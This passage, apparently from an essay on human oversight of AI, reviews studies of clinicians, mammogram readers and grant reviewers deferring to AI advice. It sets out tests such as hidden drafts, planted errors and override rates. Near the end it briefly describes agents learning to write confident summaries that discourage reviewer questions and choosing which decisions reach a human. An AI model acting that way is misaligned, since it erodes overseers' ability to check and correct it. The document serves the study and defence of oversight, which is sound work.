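The Mars radiologists held on to their first answers, but other physicians have given theirs up, even when the AI was completely wrong. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then lowered its accuracy in steps. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and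 none of the last ten.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others classified the recording, saw the recommendation and then gave a final answer. The researchers expected that answering first would help physicians catch the AI's mistakes.

Averaged over all 40 recordings, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation performed about as well as those who saw it first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Because there were only two possible answers, the physicians who answered first ended up with the AI's wrong answer 48% of the time, and the others did so 35% of the time.

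The trial is too small to show that answering first does harm. Scores varied widely within each group of 24, and the 95% interval for the gap in the last block runs from about 2 points in favor of answering first to 27 points against it. But that interval makes a large benefit unlikely when an AI fails completely, which is when a hospital would most want a benefit.

Few physicians noticed the failure, although in the last block the researchers had paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked about changes in the system. Answering first made no clear difference to this either.

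Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI. In the group that answered first, physicians' initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers call this explanation tentative and also mention automation bias and the authority an AI's output may have.

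Self-doubt was reasonable, given what the physicians knew at the start. A physician who is right 80% of the time should usually defer to an AI that is right 96% of the time. But if their errors are unrelated, she should expect to disagree with it on only about 22% of recordings. If they disagree on most of ten consecutive recordings, the 96% figure is probably wrong. The physicians had to notice this pattern from memory while concentrating on one heart recording at a time.

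Schlicker and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures in the last block from the effect of the AI's errors. However, physicians who answered first saw the same mismatched material, and their initial classifications stayed accurate. This suggests that the AI's recommendations caused most of the decline in that group. A real malfunction would probably be more gradual or more erratic, and physicians would know more about the patient.

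Confidence may also explain why these physicians behaved so differently from the radiologists. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their usual work. The physicians rated their own skill with heart sounds at 3 out of 5 on average, and nearly half had no professional experience. Reviewers who are sure of their first answer may ignore good advice, and those who are unsure may abandon a correct answer. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but if it is true, the same procedure can cause opposite problems in different reviewers.

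### A first answer on record is not a better final answer

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer may give an organization an independent first answer on record, a better final answer, or reviewers who keep their skills. The procedure can achieve one of these without the others, so an organization should decide which it wants before judging whether the procedure works.

The heart-sound trial produced independent first answers, but the final answers were no better. This could happen as follows. Suppose a physician classifies ten recordings and gets eight right. The AI is wrong on all ten, so it disagrees with her eight correct answers and agrees with her two mistakes. If she switches to the AI's answer on three of the eight, she ends with five correct answers.

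A hospital that kept only her final answers would see that she does no better than chance, and might send her for more training in listening to hearts. If it also kept the answers she gave before seeing the AI's, it would see that she hears murmurs well and gave up three correct answers after seeing the AI's. Her first answers also disagreed with the AI's eight times in ten, when a 96% accurate AI should produce about two disagreements, so the hospital could discover the malfunction even if she never noticed it.

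This use of the record does not require knowing the correct answer to each case. Researchers often compare people's answers before and after they receive advice, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) does to measure reliance on AI. An organization can do the same with its own reviewers.

Some revisions improve the answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first improved their score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. If the researchers had kept only the final answers, they would have seen the net improvement but not the 12 cases in which consulting the AI lowered the score.

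For judgment calls, nobody can establish which revisions were improvements, but the first answer may be even more useful. Suppose the director writes, "Decline. She has never run a laboratory," before she opens the assistant's letter, and approves the grant after reading it. If a board member had only the recommendation and her matching signature, he couldn't tell that she had changed her mind. With her first answer, he can see that she did and check whether the letter addressed her objection. If it mentions an experienced colleague who will manage the laboratory, she probably had a good reason. If it doesn't mention management, he can ask her what changed.

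A first answer isn't necessarily independent. The director could type "approve" in two seconds, knowing she can change it later. She could also repeat a preference she learned from earlier drafts, as people did in the experiment with sad and happy faces. And if she knows the board will read both answers, she may stick with a poor first answer to avoid looking indecisive.

Recording a first answer also doesn't guarantee that the person will stick to it. One Greenfields analyst wrote a detailed plan before opening the agent and still adopted its alternatives. An organization that wants the person's own judgment to count has to decide what happens when their answer differs from the AI's. For example, it could ask for a reason or, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), let a second person decide.

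These experiments don't test whether answering first preserves skill. Schlicker and colleagues think it might, since physicians would keep practicing, and they cite research on a possible loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. The stable first answers in their trial are weak evidence, because 40 recordings are too few for anyone to lose a clinical skill. A proper test would assign physicians to work with or without answering first for months, then compare how well the two groups do without AI. If answering first does preserve skill, it could be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve diagnoses at the time.

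### The cost in time and lost advice

Answering before seeing the AI's answer adds fairly little time. The radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds per image in both groups. In Everett and colleagues' trial, answering first added 57 seconds to a case of about ten and a half minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians who followed the instructions, it added 92 seconds, or about 15%. At that rate, a physician with 20 such cases a day would need about an extra half hour.

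That is too much for routine work but may be practical for deferred cases. A developer who has to approve hundreds of commands can't write down an independent view of each one. Bondi and colleagues estimated that their system would defer about 1,000 photos a month, which would take a person at most about 3 hours to judge, compared with 302 hours for all the photos. A foundation director who receives 60 deferred proposals a year could spend 20 minutes on each before opening the letter, or 20 hours in total.

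The greater drawback may be that reviewers lose good advice. The radiologists mostly ignored an AI that was more accurate than they were. Those who answered first found it useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Withholding a draft completely is worse, because the reviewer also loses any facts in it. For example, the assistant might report in its letter that another laboratory has already tried the chemist's idea. The director needs to know this before she decides, and hiding the whole letter to protect her from its recommendation would hide this too.

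## What the AI presents, who reviews it and how independence is checked

The assistant could tell the director about the other laboratory without recommending a decision. Many reviewers, like the director, can't work without an AI's research. Their organizations can still change what the AI writes, ask someone else to review the case, or check afterwards how much the draft influenced the decision.

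### Briefs, two-sided cases and questions

The assistant could present its research on the chemist in several ways. A neutral brief would give only the budget, her record and the other laboratory's result. A two-sided brief would give the strongest cases for and against funding her. The assistant could also send only questions, such as who will manage the laboratory.

The closest test of a neutral brief is the small healthcare pilot mentioned earlier, in which written guidance made every participant more accurate. But reasons have an influence of their own, as Lane and colleagues found with subjective criteria, so an assistant that cut "I recommend approval" from its letter and kept the supporting paragraphs would still be arguing for approval.

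Herdagdelen and colleagues recommended presenting arguments for both sides after their coin-flip trial, but the trial tested only one-sided arguments. Having one model write both sides may be a weakness. If the model leans toward approval, it may find better examples for that side, and a director who picks the better argument will follow the lean without seeing it. An organization could check for this by asking the model separately which option it prefers, then showing 40 of its two-sided briefs to people who aren't deciding the cases. If they can guess the preferred side in 30 of the 40, the briefs are not balanced.

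Mitchell and colleagues propose, but don't test, "reasoning probes", which are prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" that appear at high-stakes moments. In the closest experiments, people answered before seeing the AI's answer, and this mostly didn't make their final answers more accurate. But the reply to a probe is more specific than a first answer. If the director writes that she would decline unless the chemist had managed people before, a board member can check the file for that. The risk is that if the question appears before every approval, reviewers will soon paste in the same reply each time or use one the assistant wrote.

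### Framing without a recommendation

A brief that makes no recommendation can still determine the outcome by leaving out options. Suppose the assistant asks the director to choose between funding two years of salary and funding nothing. She may never consider a six-month trial grant, which she might have preferred.

The order and wording of facts matter too. The assistant could accurately write that seven of the foundation's last ten risky grants produced no publications, or that three of the ten produced publications, including the most cited work the foundation has funded. The assistant's questions also direct attention. If it asks "Who will manage the laboratory?", the director thinks about a weakness and may not go on to ask what the foundation would lose by turning the chemist down.

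The figure reported in a summary can also settle a matter. In the earlier example of weighting farms, an assistant that gave the Greenfields board only the lower average would put the service below the threshold without making a recommendation.

A reviewer can disagree with a recommendation, but it is hard for her to notice that an option is missing. The director could list the options and facts she wants before the assistant writes anything. The foundation could also randomize whether strengths or weaknesses come first and check whether the order changes her decisions. Omissions are the hardest to catch because finding them requires reading the original proposal. A colleague could do that for one brief in ten and write down what the assistant left out.

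### Adding a second opinion

Seeing a colleague's verdict might also make a reviewer rely less on the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this by asking people whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI advised them and was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the verdict of another person who had judged the review without AI.

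These second opinions made people follow the AI less often whether it was right or wrong. When the peers were ones who usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted 12.0 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers but rejected 6.1 points more of its right ones. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the net effect on accuracy would be

0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 ≈ −1.6 points

The experiment found no significant change in accuracy. At these rates, a second opinion helps only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time. The AI may be wrong that often in deferred cases, but even for the insurer's claims, with 40% of drafts wrong, accuracy would rise by only about 1 percentage point.

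Participants followed the AI less when the peer disagreed with it, but no more when the peer agreed. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used disagreement as a rough sign of how good the AI was, without examining the review more closely. Completion times support this, since the median participant finished the whole task in 176 seconds, although each of the 20 film reviews ran to at least 280 words. Hardly anyone can read that fast, so the experiment mostly shows how second opinions affect people who skim.

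In a second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model. This made no significant difference. But people had written the second opinions in both cases, so the result doesn't show that a second AI is as useful as a colleague. A real second model might make the same mistakes as the first.

A third experiment let people request the second opinion. Only a little over a third of those given the option used it, and having it still made people reject more correct advice. The best result came from 31 people who asked at least once for the verdict of a peer who usually agreed with the AI. They accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% among similar people without the option, and they didn't reject significantly more correct answers. The comparison was exploratory, and the people who asked may have been more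 skeptical to begin with.

On a judgment call such as the chemist's grant, a colleague who would decline could show the director that there is a real choice to make. But if the colleague has read the same letter, the director may be hearing the assistant's opinion again.

### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening programmes have dealt with this problem for decades. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides, a step called arbitration.

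The second reader is most useful when she can't see the first reader's decision. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured her contribution in 99,013 screenings. The first readers' recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised the number of cancers found by 13% but added 530 false alarms.

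Many English screening centers let the second reader see the first decision, while others hide it, so that her screen shows only the word "Entered". Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared the two arrangements using records of 1.1 million women. These are their estimates for women attending their first screening:

| First reader's decision | Second reader recalls, first decision hidden | Second reader recalls, first decision visible |
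|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| No recall | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The first reader's decision influenced the second reader only when the first reader had decided to recall the woman. For every 1,000 women the first reader recalled, second readers disagreed about 302 when they couldn't see that decision and 253 when they could. The 49 women who make up the difference would normally not go to arbitration, because the two readers appear to agree. So when second readers can see the first decision, their agreement is weaker evidence, and fewer doubtful cases reach a third person.

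Readers were not randomly assigned to the two arrangements, and the centers may have differed in other ways. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women where second readers worked blind, a difference the blinding can't have caused. Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in how many cancers the centers detected. The influence on recalls was small compared with the 72 points in the coin-flip trial, though the two figures measure different things. The readers in Cooper and colleagues' study examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year and look at every image themselves.

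A first opinion seems to influence reviewers more when it comes from someone senior. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 Scottish screenings in which second readers could choose to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves. Pairs that agreed more didn't find significantly fewer cancers, but with only 11 readers the study could have missed a modest effect. If reviewers treat an AI with a strong record as a senior colleague, they may defer to it in the same way.

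### Adding AI to double reading

Several recent trials have replaced part of this system with AI. The largest completed one is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect suspicious findings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it.

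The MASAI trial is good evidence that independence shouldn't always be the goal. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the screening program found more cancers with 44% less reading, even though the radiologists worked with help from the AI. However, whether a patient has cancer is a question with a right answer, and the software was good at finding it.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, which hid the AI's results from the radiologists. One radiologist plus the AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. Neither trial compared showing the AI's result with hiding it, so their results don't show which is better.

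Independent readers also create more disagreements for someone to resolve. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used past screenings to estimate what would happen if AI replaced one of the two readers. People would do 46% fewer initial readings but 60% more arbitration. Total reading time would still fall by about a third.

A British trial called EDITH will test both arrangements. It started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and should eventually include nearly 700,000 women, Xinhua reports. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), some women will get standard double reading. In a second group, the AI will look for cancers after a human expert has read the images. In a third, the AI will go first and the experts will see its result. Images the AI rates as unlikely to show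 cancer will get one human reader instead of two, so researchers can't attribute a difference between the groups solely to the experts seeing the AI's result. The trial will also record how readers behave, which may help explain any difference.

### Comparing reviews with and without the draft

An organization can measure its own reviewers' dependence on AI by hiding some drafts at random:

1. The AI writes a draft for every deferred case, including those where the reviewer won't see it.
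2. A random draw decides whether she sees the draft.
3. She gets the same original documents and the same amount of time in both cases.
4. Someone compares how often her decisions match the drafts when she sees them and when she doesn't.

Suppose a large grant-maker does this with 400 proposals.

| | Proposals | Decisions that match the draft | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft hidden | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 |
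| Draft shown | 200 | 160 (80%) | 40 |

Seeing the draft raised agreement by 20 points. Without it, the reviewer would have disagreed 40% of the time, so the draft removed this share of her disagreements:

(0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 50%

If the reviewer copied half of the drafts at random, reversing the drafts' lean would change about half of her decisions. For mammograms where the first reader recalled the woman, the same calculation gives 4.9 / 30.2, or about 16%.

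Small samples make this estimate very uncertain. With 400 proposals, the 95% interval for the 20-point effect runs from about 11 to 29 points. With the foundation's 60 deferred proposals a year, it would run from about −3 to 43, so the foundation would need to collect data for several years or run the test with partners.

A large effect isn't necessarily bad. The reviewer may have learned about the other laboratory from the draft, and she should change her mind if that matters. To separate information from persuasion, the grant-maker could provide a brief with the facts but no recommendation for a third group of proposals. If decisions matched the draft's recommendation much more often with the full draft than with the brief, the recommendation and its arguments would be responsible for the difference.

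The test can also make a reviewer look too independent. If earlier drafts have already taught her the AI's preferences, her decisions will match the hidden drafts too, and the measured influence will be small. She could deliberately produce the same result by pasting each proposal that arrives without a draft into another assistant. The test could also exaggerate the AI's influence, because she may work harder than usual when she notices that the draft is missing.

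### Planted errors, reversed leans and override rates

Hiding drafts from a reviewer shows how much they influence her, but not whether she reads them. To test that, an organization can plant a clear mistake in a few drafts, such as a budget that doesn't add up, and record whether she catches it. Someone must correct every planted error before the decision takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest responding to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining.

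A good score on planted errors can mislead because it depends on which errors the organization chose. Workers in the study by Beck and colleagues, for example, caught most careless errors but missed most misreadings of the rules. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like and search only for those. A more basic problem is that a director could catch every wrong sum and still adopt the assistant's view of how much risk to take.

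Reversing the lean, as in the swap test, checks that directly. For each case, the AI writes one honest letter for each option, and a coin flip decides which one the reviewer reads. The reviewers should agree to this beforehand. After each decision, the organization should show them the other letter and let them reconsider before anyone outside is affected. It could also use old proposals that the reviewers haven't seen, so that no applicant's grant depends on a coin flip.

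Consent makes the test fairer but less accurate. A reviewer who knows that the AI's side may have been chosen by coin flip has reason to discount it, so the test will probably underestimate the draft's usual influence. The letters also need to be equally good. If the AI writes a weak letter for the option it dislikes, reviewers will reject it and seem independent.

Override rates are much easier to collect but harder to interpret, as the 97% approval rate for a coding agent's prompts showed. They are more useful when compared with a sample of cases in which the AI's draft is hidden from the reviewer. The grant-maker's reviewer would have disagreed with 40% of the drafts but overrode only 20% of those she saw, a rate that might seem healthy on its own. An organization should also count changes to the decision separately from changes to the wording.

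Mitchell and colleagues would also track changes over time. They consider it a warning sign if reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, if reviewers don't take longer over more complicated work, or if a reviewer stops asking for information when the stakes rise. None of these signs proves that reviewers are rubber-stamping. The cardiologists who read faster with AI still rejected much of its advice, and a falling override rate may mean that the AI has improved.

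Reviewers can easily game such measures by leaving a document open during lunch or rejecting a few harmless drafts each week. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that the monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could reuse to judge performance. Reviewers who are punished for low override rates will probably override more often without exercising more judgment.

### Supporting people who oversee agents

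An AI agent may take hundreds of steps, and the person overseeing it has to follow its plan while doing their own work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this wears down the attention and skill that oversight needs. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a system can do by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

They also describe how tired reviewers could make the system worse. If a developer trains an agent on approvals and tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions. They propose checking whether an agent's style changes as its user gets tired.

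Many of their other proposals concern the organization more than the software:

- People regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that they can still judge its work.
- They take breaks, and several people share the oversight of long tasks.
- The person who approves the output isn't someone who benefits from its approval.
- Managers drop productivity targets that discourage careful review.

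The last two would have applied at Cigna, which used monthly scorecards. They also don't depend on a reviewer noticing that her attention has slipped. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that collects ideas from several fields without testing them together. An organization that adopted all of them might spend more on oversight than it saved by using the agent.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize, often before understanding the whole plan. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that no interface can fix an exhausting schedule or give reviewers expertise they lack.

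A more practical objection is that organizations should save this effort for the few decisions that need human judgment. An agent that renames files doesn't need review by a rested expert with no stake in the outcome. This objection largely fits Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals. They recommend limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that people can focus on decisions that "genuinely require human judgement", and using automated checks for the rest.

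I think the objection is right about cost, but someone still has to identify those few decisions. If the agent does it, its own preferences can affect which questions a person sees. For example, "measure yield per hectare" looks like a technical step, so an agent might never flag it as a choice about what the cooperative values.

An organization can check whether an agent refers the right decisions to people by sampling the ones it kept. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 decisions and refers 10 to a person. An expert examines a random 50 of the other 990 and finds 2 that a person should have made. That suggests the agent kept about 40 such decisions, four times as many as it referred. Even the best possible review of the 10 referred cases would not catch them. The estimate is very uncertain because the sample is small.
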